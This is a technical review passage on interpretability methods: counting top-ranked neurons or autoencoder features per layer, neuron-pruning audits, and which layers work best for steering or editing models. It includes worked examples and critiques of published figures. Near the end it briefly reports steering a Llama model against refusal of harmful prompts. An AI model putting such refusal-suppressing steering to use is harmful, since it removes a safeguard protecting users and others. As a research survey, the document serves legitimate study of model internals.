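A small published example uses OthelloGPT, a transformer trained only on lists of moves from Othello, a board game in which players capture pieces by flipping them to their own colour. In *How GPT Learns Layer by Layer*, Du, Hong and colleagues (2025) trained an eight-layer version and looked for the layers that represent stable tiles, which no later move can flip. They scored each autoencoder feature by how well it predicted the stability of each of the 64 tiles, and counted the feature-tile pairs with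 an AUROC above 0.8. They then repeated the analysis with a second random seed.

The paper lists 20 features for each seed. Adding up their pairs by layer gives these totals, which leave out a few pairs without a stated layer:

| Layer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs, first seed | 8 | 45 | 46 | 47 | 18 | 16 | 6 | 6 |
| Pairs, second seed | 19 | 33 | 32 | 44 | 26 | 14 | 14 | 17 |
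| Distinct features, first seed | 2 | 4 | 8 | 4 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Distinct features, second seed | 3 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 6 |

Du and colleagues conclude that layer 1 and layers 5 to 8 do not appear to learn stability, but their count of feature-tile pairs is weak support for this. With the first seed, layer 5 has more than twice as many pairs as layer 1, but its best feature has an AUROC of only 0.85, compared with 0.88 in layer 1. Layer 4 has slightly more pairs than layer 2, but its best feature has an AUROC of 0.90, compared with 0.95 in layer 2. More than half of layer 4's pairs come from one feature that passes the threshold for 26 tiles. Counting distinct features instead of pairs puts layer 3 first with the first seed. With the second seed, it puts layer 4 first and layer 8 second, ahead of layers 2 and 3.

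There is also some reason to think the later layers contain the information. Under the definition Du and colleagues use, stability depends only on which tiles are occupied. An occupied corner is stable, an occupied edge tile is stable if it is next to a stable tile, and an occupied interior tile is stable if all eight of its neighbours are. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, trained linear probes on another OthelloGPT to predict whether each tile was empty, the current player's or the opponent's. Accuracy rose from 90.9% at the first layer they probed to 99.6% at the second-last, and was 99.5% at the last. Du and colleagues' probes for tile contents also improved with depth.

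The later layers therefore contain nearly all the facts that determine stability. Stability might still be harder to read directly from those layers. A stability probe on each layer would have settled the question, but Du and colleagues did not train one. They acknowledge the differences between seeds and suggest that their features may respond to simpler patterns, such as filled corners and edges.

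### Copies of one signal at different scales

Rankings by probe weight have a further problem when several layers carry the same signal, which is likely because the residual stream passes earlier information forward. Ghilardi, Belotti and Molinari (2024), in *Efficient Training of Sparse Autoencoders for Large Language Models via Layer Groups*, trained a single autoencoder on the first 11 of Pythia-160M's 12 layers, and it reconstructed their states nearly as well as 11 separate autoencoders did. They infer that adjacent layers share a set of features. If each layer has its own autoencoder, a ranking pooled across layers could list the same feature several times.

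Suppose a signal $s$ is exactly the quantity that a probe has to predict, and that it appears in three layers at scales 1, 2 and 4:

$$x_1 = s, \qquad x_2 = 2s, \qquad x_3 = 4s.$$

A probe on any one of these layers can predict $s$ perfectly, so all three are equally informative. A single probe on all three predicts

$$w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2 + w_3 x_3 = (w_1 + 2w_2 + 4w_3)\,s,$$

which is correct whenever $w_1 + 2w_2 + 4w_3 = 1$. Infinitely many sets of weights satisfy this condition, and the penalty on the weights decides between them.

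A weak ridge penalty favours the solution with the smallest $w_1^2 + w_2^2 + w_3^2$. Minimising this sum under the condition, with a multiplier $\mu$, gives

$$2w_1 = \mu, \qquad 2w_2 = 2\mu, \qquad 2w_3 = 4\mu.$$

The weights are therefore proportional to the scales. Substituting them into the condition gives $\mu(1 + 4 + 16)/2 = 1$, so

$$w_1 = \tfrac{1}{21}, \qquad w_2 = \tfrac{2}{21}, \qquad w_3 = \tfrac{4}{21}.$$

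A stronger ridge penalty shrinks all three by the same factor and leaves their order unchanged.

The lasso penalises $|w_1| + |w_2| + |w_3|$ instead. Producing the whole prediction takes a weight of 1 on layer 1, 1/2 on layer 2, or 1/4 on layer 3, so the penalty is smallest when all the weight is on layer 3.

Suppose each layer has 100 neurons, carrying 100 unrelated and equally important signals that are repeated across the three layers in this way. With either penalty, the top 100 neurons all come from layer 3, so the counts are 0, 0 and 100 even though the layers are equally informative. Activations may well grow with depth in a residual stream, because a sum of unrelated updates of similar length gets longer as more are added. The count would then favor later layers even if they carried no more information.

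The elastic net, which combines both penalties, falls in between. Write $c_i$ for the scale of copy $i$, $\lambda_1$ for the strength of the lasso part and $\lambda_2$ for that of the ridge part. The solution has the form

$$w_i = \max\!\left(0,\ \frac{\mu c_i - \lambda_1}{2\lambda_2}\right),$$

so a copy gets no weight unless its scale exceeds $\lambda_1/\mu$. If that threshold is 1.5, the three weights are 0, 1/22 and 5/22. None of this depends on the loss function, because with exact copies the loss depends only on the combined coefficient of $s$.

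Scale can also have the opposite effect. If the three layers carry different signals that matter equally, a probe with little or no penalty gives them weights of 1, 1/2 and 1/4, so the neurons with the largest values rank lowest. Knowing the scales is therefore not enough to correct a ranking, because the direction of the error also depends on how much the layers duplicate each other.

Standardising every neuron to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 makes the three copies identical. Ridge then gives them equal weights. For the lasso, all non-negative weights with the same total are equally good, whether the weight is all on layer 1, all on layer 3, or split evenly, so the result depends on the fitting algorithm, its starting point or small chance variations in the data. Adding any ridge penalty to the lasso gives exact copies equal weights, but if one copy is slightly less noisy than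 the others, a strong lasso penalty can still give it most of the weight.

### What this means for nearly tied layers

Layers 1, 2 and 3 of ELMo are nearly tied in a layer sweep for parts of speech. Durrani and colleagues argued that their count could separate these layers because it has a clear peak at layer 1.

The copies example suggests another explanation for the peak. If the three layers carry nearly the same signals, an elastic net can turn a slight difference in noise or scale into a sharp peak. The paper doesn't say whether the activations were standardised, and the survey by Sajjad and colleagues that recommends doing so came out a year later. A cleaner signal or larger values in layer 1 could explain the peak, but growth in scale with depth could not, because among copies it would favour layer 3 over layer 1. If layer 1 had the cleaner signal, the count would have found a real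 advantage but exaggerated its size.

The balance between the ridge and lasso penalties may also influence which layers the top neurons come from, because the search procedure set it separately for each model. For parts of speech, the ridge penalty was ten times the lasso penalty in BERT and XLNet, equal to it in the transformer ELMo, and a tenth of it in the original ELMo. A relatively strong ridge penalty tends to spread weight over copies of the same information, which could partly explain why BERT's top neurons came from every layer. But XLNet had the same penalties as BERT, and its top neurons came mostly from the lower layers. The original ELMo had the strongest lasso penalty relative to ridge, and its top neurons still came from every layer. The penalties therefore do not explain the main differences between the models, though they may affect how sharp each peak is.

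### Layers with different numbers of units

If relevance has nothing to do with depth, a layer with $n_\ell$ of the model's $N$ units has an expected count of

$$\mathbb{E}[c_\ell(k)] = k\,\frac{n_\ell}{N}.$$

Suppose layer A has an autoencoder with 16,384 features and layer B has one with 65,536. Layer B has 80% of the combined features, so the top 100 would split 20 to 80 on average by chance, with a standard deviation of 4. If the actual split is 30 to 70, layer B has the higher raw count, but layer A has 1.5 times as many top features as expected by chance and layer B has 0.875 times as many.

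A chance baseline is useful even when all layers have the same width, because some layer will have the highest count even if the neurons are ranked at random. For the top 400 neurons in BERT, the count expected by chance is about 31 per layer, with a standard deviation of about 5, so the highest of the 13 counts would typically be around 40. This assumes that the neurons are independent. If they came in groups of five that always rank together, the standard deviation would rise to about 12, and a highest count of 50 would be unremarkable.

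Some autoencoder features are dead (they never activate), which complicates the baseline. If half of layer B's features are dead, the expected split is 33 to 67, and if three-quarters are dead, it is 50 to 50. The pool should therefore include only live features.

Feature splitting, which tends to increase with the size of the dictionary, can raise or lower the count depending on the score. Suppose layer A has one feature that activates on every text about a country and on nothing else. Layer B's larger dictionary has ten features instead, each for a different group of countries and each active on a tenth of those texts. A feature that activates on a share $q$ of the texts with the property, and on none without it, has

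$$\text{AUROC} = q + \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - q) = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{q}{2}.$$

Each of layer B's ten features therefore has an AUROC of only 0.55. With a cut-off of 0.8, layer A has a count of 1 and layer B a count of 0. But if the score is precision, the share of a feature's activations that fall on texts with the property, all ten features score perfectly and layer B has a count of 10. A probe on layer A and a probe that adds up layer B's ten features both detect the property perfectly.

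### Autoencoders with the wrong sparsity

An autoencoder's L0 is the average number of features it activates per token. Researchers set it before or during training, and often assume that lowering it simply trades accuracy for simplicity. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) found in *Sparse but Wrong* that a wrong value changes what the features represent.

The first experiment used artificial data with five known features. Each was present 40% of the time, so two were active on average, and the first tended to occur with each of the other four. An autoencoder with an L0 of 2 recovered all five. With an L0 of 1.8, training mixed the first feature into the directions of the other four, even though training started from the correct solution. Someone counting learned features related to the first one could find one at an L0 of 2 and up to five at an L0 of 1.8, although the data are the same.

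Training favors this mixing because it reduces reconstruction error. In a larger test with 50 features and a true L0 of 11, an autoencoder limited to an L0 of 5 had a reconstruction error of 2.73, while the correct dictionary had an error of 4.88 under the same limit. Setting L0 above the true value also caused mixing but left many features correct, whereas setting it too low affected all of them.

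In Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, probes that use only a few autoencoder features worked best when the autoencoder's L0 was around 200. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso report that published autoencoders very often have an L0 below 100. The best L0 was similar at layers 5 and 12 of Gemma, so one setting may suit several layers, but two layers are not much evidence. They also suspect that a single L0 can be too high for some features and too low for others in the same autoencoder.

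Their check for a low L0 needs no labels. It projects $b$ ordinary activations onto all $h$ feature directions, sorts the $b \times h$ values from highest to lowest, and takes the value at position $n \times b$, with $n$ around half of $h$. Most features should be irrelevant to any given text, so this value should be close to zero. A large value suggests the directions are mixtures. Before comparing counts between two layers, one could run this check on both autoencoders to see whether one is clearly worse.

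### How the cut-off changes the result

Suppose layer A has 10 features with AUROCs above 0.95, layer B has 200 between 0.75 and 0.90, and no other feature reaches 0.75. The top $k = 10$ features are all in layer A. With $k = 20$ the layers tie, and with $k = 100$ layer B leads 90 to 10. If $k$ is the size of the whole pool, the count is the number of features in each layer and contains no information about the task.

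Rules for choosing $k$ don't remove this dependence. When Durrani and colleagues raised the allowed accuracy loss from half a point to two points, their list of neurons for grammatical roles in the transformer version of ELMo shrank from 2,365 to 716, although the model was the same.

The cut-off can also affect which ranking looks better. *Faithfulness to Refusal* compared two methods of ranking the neurons in LLaMA-3.2-3B, integrated gradients and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), by removing the neurons that each ranked lowest. Removing 20% of the neurons did much less damage under the integrated gradients ranking, but removing 25% did less damage under the LRP ranking.

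### An audit of neuron rankings

That comparison was part of a broader audit, published in July 2026, of how well different scores identify the neurons that a model needs for ordinary text. A neuron here is one row of a weight matrix, and setting the row to zero silences one output of that matrix. LLaMA-3.1-8B has about 1.38 million such rows. The researchers ranked them all together, using several scores:

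- Magnitude is the average absolute weight in the row.
- Wanda multiplies each weight by the typical size of its input and adds up the results.
- Mean activation is the average absolute output of the row.
- LRP starts from the model's output and distributes credit backwards, layer by layer.
- Integrated gradients adds up the effect on the output as a value rises from zero.

They then set the lowest-ranked 30% of rows to zero and measured perplexity on Wikipedia text. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so lower is better. The intact model's perplexity was 10.6. If a ranking is good, removing its lowest rows should raise perplexity only slightly. To measure stability, the researchers compared rankings based on 8 and on 128 text samples.

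| Ranking | Rank correlation, 8 against 128 samples | Perplexity without the lowest 30% | Layers with the highest scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magnitude | uses no text | 1,050,000 | Late |
| Wanda | 0.9998 | 360,083 | Late |
| Mean activation | 0.994 | 139,874 | Fairly even |
| Integrated gradients | 0.965 | 97.8 | Early to middle |
| LRP | 0.913 | 830 | Early to middle |
| Random rows | – | 762,286 | – |

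Counting top-ranked rows would probably favor a late layer with Wanda and an earlier one with integrated gradients, for the same model and task. The two rankings are in roughly opposite order, with a correlation of −0.58. Stability doesn't help to choose between them, because the most stable ranking was among the worst. Wanda depends largely on the weights, which don't change with the text.

This test concerns the bottom of each ranking, but a count uses the top, where mean activation did better. Removing its top 5% of rows raised perplexity to 715,000, compared with 653,000 for integrated gradients and 611,000 for LRP. Removing a random 5% gave a perplexity of 101 in one set of draws and 5,647 in another. The differences among the three largest values mean little, since a model guessing uniformly among its tokens would have a perplexity of about 128,000. Mean activation can evidently find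 some essential rows, but it ranks others near the bottom. Magnitude and Wanda were worse, because removing their lowest 5% did more damage than removing their highest 5%.

The audit also tested whether the good results of LRP and integrated gradients came from choosing the right rows or only the right layers. For each method, the researchers removed the same number of rows from each layer as the method did, but picked the rows at random within the layer:

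| Rows set to zero | Perplexity, LLaMA-3.1-8B | Perplexity, Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest 30% by LRP | 830 | 724 |
| Random rows, same number per layer as LRP | 459 | 649 |
| Lowest 30% by integrated gradients | 97.8 | 229 |
| Random rows, same number per layer as integrated gradients | 1,301 | 3,239 |
| Random rows from the whole model | 762,286 | 7,190,000 |

The paper compares these controls only with a ranking that combines both methods, which reached 66.1 on LLaMA, and concludes that depth alone does not explain the combined ranking's success. The two methods differ when each is compared with its own control. Removing random rows at the same depths did slightly less damage than removing the rows LRP ranked lowest, so LRP's distribution over layers accounts for its whole advantage over random removal. For integrated gradients, choosing particular rows within each layer reduced perplexity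 by a further factor of 13 on LLaMA and 14 on Qwen, so the distribution over layers is not enough to explain its advantage.

LRP's distribution over layers was informative even though its choice of rows within a layer added nothing, so a per-layer count can be more reliable than the list of rows it is based on. But the experiment shows only where a model can lose rows and still predict text. A layer that can lose rows may still be an excellent place to read a property that earlier layers have computed.

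### Making a count more reliable

Most of these problems have simple remedies, which work best in this order:

1. Standardise every unit before fitting a probe.
2. Use autoencoders with the same dictionary size and training data for every layer, check that the sparsity suits each layer, and leave out dead features.
3. Remove duplicates. Among the top 100 units there are only 4,950 pairs, so one can compute the correlation between every two units, group those above about 0.9, and count each group once in every layer where it appears. In the example with three scales, each signal would then count once for each layer, giving a tie.
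4. Estimate the chance baseline by shuffling the labels and repeating the whole ranking many times. Unlike the formula based on layer size, this also reflects differences in scale and any duplicates that remain.
5. Repeat the count for several values of $k$, such as 50, 100, 200 and 400, and treat the result as uncertain if the leading layer changes.
6. Train a separate probe on each layer and test it on texts that played no part in the ranking.

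The last step makes a count largely unnecessary for choosing a layer to read from, because it directly measures how well a probe can do on each layer. A count can still show how concentrated the information is. If a probe does well on a layer with few top-ranked units, the property is probably spread over many individually weak units, and a detector on that layer should read the whole state instead of a handful of features.

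## Whether the layer found is the right one to steer or edit

People often look for the layer that carries some information because they want to change that information. They tend to assume that the layer where it is easiest to find is also the best one to intervene on. One early test of this assumption used model editing, which changes a few weights so that the model answers a factual question differently, for example by saying that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome.

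Meng, Bau and colleagues edited facts by changing weights in the middle-layer feed-forward networks that they had identified with causal tracing. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) found that tracing results barely predict which layer is best to edit. Edits could succeed at layers where tracing showed no sign that the model stored the fact. The choice of layer predicted an edit's success far better than the tracing result for that fact did.

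The residual stream helps explain why an edit can work at a layer where tracing doesn't find the fact. Suppose layers 15 to 18 write "Paris" into the stream and layer 6 writes nothing about the city. An edit to layer 6 could still make it write a strong signal for "Rome", which might outweigh what the later layers add. Tracing is meant to locate where the model normally retrieves the fact, but an edit only has to be made where a new signal can reach the output.

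More recent tests mostly concern steering. Steering makes layers easier to compare because one can add a vector at any layer without changing the weights.

### The best layers for reading and steering emotions

Wang, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best*, compared probing and steering in three models that accept text, audio and images. They used 375 samples expressing five emotions. At each layer they computed a direction $v$ for an emotion such as joy, by subtracting the average neutral state from the average joyful one and removing the two directions along which the states varied most. They then scaled $v$ to length 1 and steered with

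$$h_\ell \leftarrow h_\ell + 0.12\,\|h_\ell\|\,v,$$

so that the push was always 12% of the length of the state. The model answered neutral prompts with up to 80 tokens of text, and a separate classifier estimated the probability that each text expressed joy. The steering effect is the rise in this probability.

In the table, layers count from 0, and a depth of 1 means the last layer:

| Model | Number of layers | Best layer for the probe (depth) | Best layer for steering (depth) | Correlation between the two curves |
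|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 28 | 27 (1.00) | 20 (0.74) | 0.45 |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 32 | 25 (0.81) | 15 (0.48) | 0.55 |
| MiniCPM-o-4.5 | 36 | 10 (0.29) | 19 (0.54) | 0.36 |

In Qwen, steering layer 18 alone raised the probability of joy by 15.2 percentage points, about seven times the 2.1 points from steering layer 27, where the probe performed best. Steering layers 10, 14, 18 and 22 together raised it by 54.9 points. The headline result, that steering the middle-to-late layers was 26 times as effective, compares the combined effect of these four layers with that of layer 27 alone.

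Even the sevenfold gap is uncertain. The 95% interval is −0.4 to 31.3 points for layer 18 and −7.8 to 12.8 points for layer 27. The ratio is also very sensitive to the smaller number. If layer 27 had given 4 points, which is well within its interval, the ratio would be less than four.

A sweep of all 28 layers is better evidence because it used 100 texts per layer for each emotion and strength instead of 30. Steering at layer 18 raised joy by 19.4 points, while steering at any of the first six layers or the last three, which include layer 27, had almost no effect. This supports the claim that layer 27 is a bad place to steer, whatever the exact ratio is.

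Probe accuracy can still help in choosing a layer. Wang and colleagues decided in advance to count probing and steering as dissociated if their peaks were at least five layers apart or if the correlation between their curves was below 0.30. The peaks were at least that far apart in all three models, but no model had a correlation below 0.30. Layers with higher probe accuracy also tended to steer better. In Qwen, this relation did not hold towards the end of the network, where probe accuracy kept rising while steering stopped working.

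Steering fails at the last layer because only the final normalisation and the output head come after it, so no later layer can turn a push towards joy into a different choice of subject or tone. Choosing a layer by probe accuracy but excluding the last few layers would avoid this failure. The probe scores for Qwen are also unusual, because the probes were trained on audio or images and tested on text. The accuracy of a probe trained on text might peak at a different layer.

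Wang and colleagues call the band of good steering layers an architectural invariant and recommend depths of about 0.5 to 0.75 for new models. Three models are not enough to establish this, since three depths drawn at random between 0 and 1 would all lie within 0.26 of each other about one time in six. One of the three, MiniCPM, also provides little evidence. Steering four of its layers raised joy by only 2.2 points, with an interval that includes zero, so its best layer may be only slightly better than the others.

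In an independent check, *From Geometry to Behavior* (Xu, 2026) steered models towards explaining things by analogy and tested every layer. In seven instruction-tuned models, the best layers were at depths of 0.35 to 0.67, but only two of the seven were between 0.48 and 0.74. This supports steering somewhere in the middle of the network, but not in that narrower band specifically.

### Using the logit lens to predict where steering works

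Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, uses a different measure of readability. Instead of training a probe, this method applies the logit lens at each layer and records how often the right answer is the top-ranked token:

$$A_{\text{lin}}(\ell) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\!\left[\arg\max_v \left(\text{LayerNorm}[h_\ell^{(i)}]\,W_U\right)_v = t_i\right].$$

Here $t_i$ is the correct next token for prompt $i$. The main experiments used Gemma-2-2B, which has 26 layers, and five families of prompts: arithmetic, geography, sequences such as the days of the week, changes to word form such as plurals, and analogies.

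For each family, Billa picked one target answer, such as "November". The steering vector was the average state on prompts with that answer minus the average state on the other prompts. Adding this vector to the state on the other prompts should make the model more likely to give the target answer, and the steering effect is the increase in that answer's probability.

On all five families, logit-lens accuracy was zero from layer 0 to layer 15 and rose sharply between layers 18 and 24. Steering at the middle layer had almost no effect. The correlation between logit-lens accuracy and the steering effect across layers ranged from 0.72 to 0.87 within families, partly because both rose with depth. After controlling for depth, the correlation over all families was 0.51.

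The proposed explanation is alignment with the output head. Write $C(h)$ for the logit-lens scores of a state $h$. If the head is approximately linear, adding a steering vector $d$ gives

$$C(h_\ell + d) \approx C(h_\ell) + C(d).$$

The change in the scores is then $C(d)$ for every prompt. Suppose "November" has a probability of 1%, and $C(d)$ adds 5 to its score and nothing to any other token's. This multiplies its odds by $e^5$, or about 148, and raises its probability to about 60%. If $C(d)$ is instead largest for unrelated tokens, those tokens become more likely.

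Two examples from Gemma-2-2B fit this account. For the vector that separates Asia from Europe, the target word was the third-highest token in $C(d)$, and steering raised its probability by 20 percentage points. For the vector that separates odd from even numbers, the target word ranked below 13,000th, and steering raised its probability by less than one point. Logit-lens accuracy for odd and even numbers was moderate, at 27%, so accuracy alone would have been a misleading predictor of the steering effect.

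The approximation leaves out every layer between $\ell$ and the output. This matters little at layer 24 of 26 but a lot at layer 13, where later layers could transform a direction that the output head cannot yet use into one that it can. The account therefore explains why steering can work late in the network, but it does not imply that steering must fail earlier.

### How well the logit lens chooses a layer

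Billa compared several ways of choosing a layer with an exhaustive search over all 26. The numbers are increases in the probability of the target answer, in percentage points:

| Family | Best of all layers | Highest logit-lens accuracy, last layer excluded | Always the second-to-last layer | Highest accuracy of a trained probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequences | 35.0 | 35.0 | 35.0 | 0.4 |
| Word changes | 24.4 | 24.3 | 24.3 | – |
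| Analogies | 14.9 | 14.9 | 14.9 | – |
| Arithmetic | 13.0 | 13.0 | 12.0 | 11.3 |
| Geography | 8.4 | 8.4 | 6.6 | 3.4 |

The logit lens's results are almost perfect here only because the rule excludes the last layer. Without that exclusion, it gives a near-best layer for four of the five families but fails on geography, where its accuracy peaks at the last layer. Steering at that layer has only 0.1% of the effect that it has at the best layer.

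Always choosing the second-to-last layer gave the same result as the logit lens for three families, 92% of the best effect for arithmetic, and 79% for geography, so the logit lens added little to this simple rule in this model. The tuned lens usually decodes intermediate states better, but it was worse at choosing layers. It found the best layer for geography, but its choices gave less than half of the best effect for three of the other families.

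The trained probe did worst. Its accuracy was above 93% at every layer, yet steering at the early layers had no effect. For sequences, steering at the layer where the probe was most accurate gave an increase of only 0.4 points out of an available 35.

This result is a reason not to choose a steering layer by probe accuracy, but the test may have put probes at a disadvantage. The paper describes the probe as separating two groups. If one group is the prompts with the target answer and the other is all the rest, their sizes are very unequal. Only 10 of the 433 sequence prompts have the answer "November", so a classifier that always chose "other" would be right 97.7% of the time. The same strategy would score 90% on geography and 88% on arithmetic. Accuracy above 93% would then mean little, and small differences between layers would mean even less. A probe with balanced classes and a control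 task might have identified a better layer.

### Predicting whether a concept can be steered at all

The logit lens may be more useful for deciding which concepts are worth trying to steer. Billa built pairs of answers such as "Europe" and "Asia" or "metal" and "wood", with balanced groups and consistent templates, and compared each pair's highest logit-lens accuracy at any layer with its largest steering effect at any layer. Across up to 24 pairs, the rank correlation was between 0.86 and 0.91 in five models.

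Many of these pairs have a logit-lens accuracy near zero and almost no steering effect, which raises the correlation even if accuracy doesn't predict the steering effect in the remaining pairs. Among pairs with an accuracy above 10%, the correlation was between 0.84 and 0.93 in three models. It fell to 0.52 in Gemma-2-2B (12 pairs) and 0.50 in Pythia-2.8B (9 pairs), but with so few pairs, correlations of that size could easily be due to chance.

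A low logit lens score may also mean that the information is missing from the state, or that it is present in a form the output head cannot read. Billa trained a small nonlinear network to correct each state before it reached the head. For sequences, the corrected states gave the right answer more than 90% of the time from layer 5, while the logit lens on its own stayed at zero until layer 18. A low score on the logit lens therefore doesn't rule out steering by other methods.

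The measure requires a single-token answer because the logit lens scores one token at a time. It therefore works for "November" but not for concepts like politeness or honesty, which have no single corresponding token. Billa suggests checking the first token of a longer answer, or adding up the probabilities of all the tokens that fit a concept, but has not tested these extensions systematically.

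### Why the two studies favour different depths

The steering results for factual answers and for emotions seem to conflict. In Gemma-2-2B, the best layers for factual answers were 22 to 24 of 26, a relative depth of about 0.9 or more. The best layers for emotions were at relative depths of 0.48 to 0.74.

The conflict is clearest in Qwen2.5-Omni, where Wang and colleagues also applied the logit lens. Up to layer 22, the word for the target emotion typically ranked around ten-thousandth among all tokens, and at layer 23 it rose to the top two. Steering towards joy worked best at layer 18, where logit-lens accuracy would have been about zero. The layer with the highest logit-lens accuracy would have been layer 23 or later, and steering had almost no effect from layer 25 onwards.

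One possible reason is that the studies measured different outcomes. Billa measured the probability of one specific word immediately after the prompt, which steering at a late layer can raise directly. Wang and colleagues scored whole passages, which can be joyful without containing the word "joy". Changing the state before the model has settled on its next words probably helps make a passage joyful, because later layers can then produce words that suit both the emotion and the subject.

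However, measuring a single token doesn't always favour late layers. Nelwan and Wicaksono steered models on yes/no questions about traits and measured the probability of one answer, but steering was effective in a middle band of layers. This is probably because a trait doesn't correspond to one word. A conscientious person would answer "yes" to some questions and "no" to others, so later layers still have to combine the trait with the question.

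The kind of concept may therefore matter more than the length of the text that researchers score. Steering at a late layer can be enough to produce one particular word, but steering toward a property that affects many possible words probably requires some later layers to compute its effects.

Billa's test of refusal fits this explanation. In a 16-layer Llama model, steering against refusal had a strong effect from about the middle of the network onwards. Across eight layers, the steering effect had a correlation of 0.945 with how well the layer separated harmful from harmless prompts. Steering had practically no effect at four of these layers, all among the first six, so the correlation mostly reflects a contrast between early and later layers.

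The strength of the push is another possible cause. Wang and colleagues scaled the push to the length of the state at every layer, whereas Billa added the difference between the averages for the two groups of prompts without rescaling it. If those averages are close together at layer 13 and far apart at layer 24, Billa's push is much weaker at layer 13, and poor results there could be due to the strength instead of the layer. Strength also changed the best layer in Qwen2.5-Omni, which for the three emotions together was layer 18 with a push of 8% and layer 20 with a push of 12%.

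To separate these explanations, one could steer the same emotion at the same strengths and score the result in both ways. Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues (2026), in *Stories in Space*, use a suitable single-token measure. They ask a model to rate how happy a story is from 0 to 10, and average the possible ratings by their probabilities:

$$y = \frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=0}^{10} i \cdot p(i).$$

They report that steering shifts these ratings. If the same layer worked best for shifting the rating and for making free text happier, the difference between the two studies would be due to the concept or the steering strength. If a later layer worked best for shifting the rating, the outcome measure would explain at least part of the difference.

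### Predicting the best layer from its geometry

Several researchers have tried to predict the best steering layer without testing every one. Wang and colleagues propose that a layer needs both readable information and enough later layers to act on it:

$$\text{steer}(\ell) \propto \max(0,\ \text{probe}(\ell) - \theta) \times \max(0,\ L_{\max} - \ell - \tau).$$

Here $\text{probe}(\ell)$ is the accuracy of the probe, $L_{\max}$ is the index of the last layer, and $\theta$ and $\tau$ are thresholds. The formula gives the best layer exactly in Qwen but is off by one layer in Phi-4 and by nine in MiniCPM. The two successes are weak evidence because the researchers fitted both thresholds separately for each model to predict one number, the position of the peak. A real test would set the thresholds using some models and predict the best layer in others.

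Xu looks for the layer at which the steering direction stabilizes. At each layer, the steering vector is the average state on prompts that ask for an analogy minus the average state on prompts that ask for a literal explanation. Its direction changes from layer to layer early in the model and becomes stable later. One might expect steering to work best near this transition, after the model has computed the concept but before it has determined the output words.

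The table compares the transition with the best layer from a full sweep, in which a language model judged the steered answers to 100 prompts:

| Model | Number of layers | Base model: best layer / transition | Instruction-tuned model: best layer / transition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 26 | 2 / 18 | 9 / 20 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 42 | 5 / 26 | 18 / 28 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 46 | 0 / 25 | 16 / 24 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | 15 / 18 | 11 / 19 |
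| Qwen-2.5-7B | 28 | 18 / 24 | 18 / 24 |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 48 | 29 / 32 | 24 / 32 |
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 64 | 45 / 48 | 25 / 46 |

The best layer for steering comes 3 to 25 layers before the transition in all 14 models, though Xu describes the best layers as near the transition. The three Gemma base models are among those with the largest distances, but their results mean little because steering barely worked at any layer. Their best scores were between 1.36 and 1.88 on a scale from 1 to 5. Steering did work in the instruction-tuned models, where the median distance was still 8 layers and the distance in Qwen-2.5-32B was 21.

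The two versions of Qwen-2.5-32B also suggest that the direction of the steering vector doesn't determine the best layer. In each pair of Qwen models, the base and instruction-tuned versions' vectors had a cosine similarity of at least 0.94 where they were most alike. Yet the best layer of the 32-billion-parameter model was 45 before instruction tuning and 25 after it. The difference could be noise if many layers work about equally well. Otherwise, instruction tuning changed how later layers respond to nearly the same vector.

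### TopoSteer

Nguyen, Gutiérrez-del-Pozo and colleagues (2026), in *TOPOSTEER*, score a layer by how widely individual examples vary. Their data consist of yes/no questions about six traits or goals, each paired once with the answer that fits the trait and once with the opposite answer. For pair $i$, they standardise the states and take the difference

$$\delta_i = \tilde{h}(x_i^+) - \tilde{h}(x_i^-).$$

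The usual steering vector is the average of such differences, computed on the original states. The score is instead the total length of the minimum spanning tree of the differences, which is the shortest network of straight lines that connects them all when they are plotted as points. For points at (0, 0), (3, 0) and (3, 4), the tree has one line of length 3 and one of length 4, so the score is 7. The method steers the layers with the highest scores. A variant first scales every difference to length 1, so that only their directions count.

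This can reverse a ranking based on how well a layer separates the two classes. Suppose the average difference stays fixed while the variation between examples grows by a factor $\sigma$. Separation is then

$$D(\sigma) = \frac{B}{B + \sigma^2 W},$$

where $B$ measures the distance between the classes and $W$ their spread. If $B = W = 1$, doubling $\sigma$ from 1 to 2 lowers the separation from 0.5 to 0.2, while the tree becomes twice as long.

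The calculation proves that the two criteria can disagree, but not that the layer with more variation is better to steer. That layer might be worse, because the method adds the same average vector to every input, and an average represents examples less well when they vary more. The argument for the score therefore depends on the experiments.

These covered five models from the Llama and Qwen families. The table gives the average probability of the answer that fits the trait, calculated from the paper's results for each model. Without steering, the average was 75.3%.

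| How the layers are chosen | One layer | Two layers | Three layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best separation of the two classes | 76.5% | 77.9% | 77.0% |
| At random from the middle third | 76.6% | 78.0% | 77.8% |
| LayerNavigator | 77.7% | 79.9% | 78.9% |
| TopoSteer, standard score | 78.0% | 79.3% | 79.4% |
| TopoSteer, differences of length 1 | 79.2% | 83.1% | 82.2% |

LayerNavigator, an earlier method, adds a measure of separation to a measure of how consistently the examples point in the same direction. Nguyen and colleagues report that TopoSteer beat it in 10 of 15 comparisons, but that count holds only for the variant that uses differences of length 1. TopoSteer's standard score won seven, lost seven and tied one.

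Most of the variant's advantage comes from one model, Qwen2.5-3B, where it beat LayerNavigator by 7 to 14 points. On the other four models, it led by less than one point on average. Choosing layers by separation is the closest to choosing a layer by probe accuracy, and it did no better than picking layers at random from the middle third.

The layers chosen in Qwen2.5-3B also call for caution, because the variant picked the last of the 36 for every task when allowed only one. If the steering is applied after that layer's own computation, it shifts the balance between "yes" and "no" by roughly the same amount for every question, regardless of which answer fits the trait. This can still raise the average if the model otherwise gives one answer too often.

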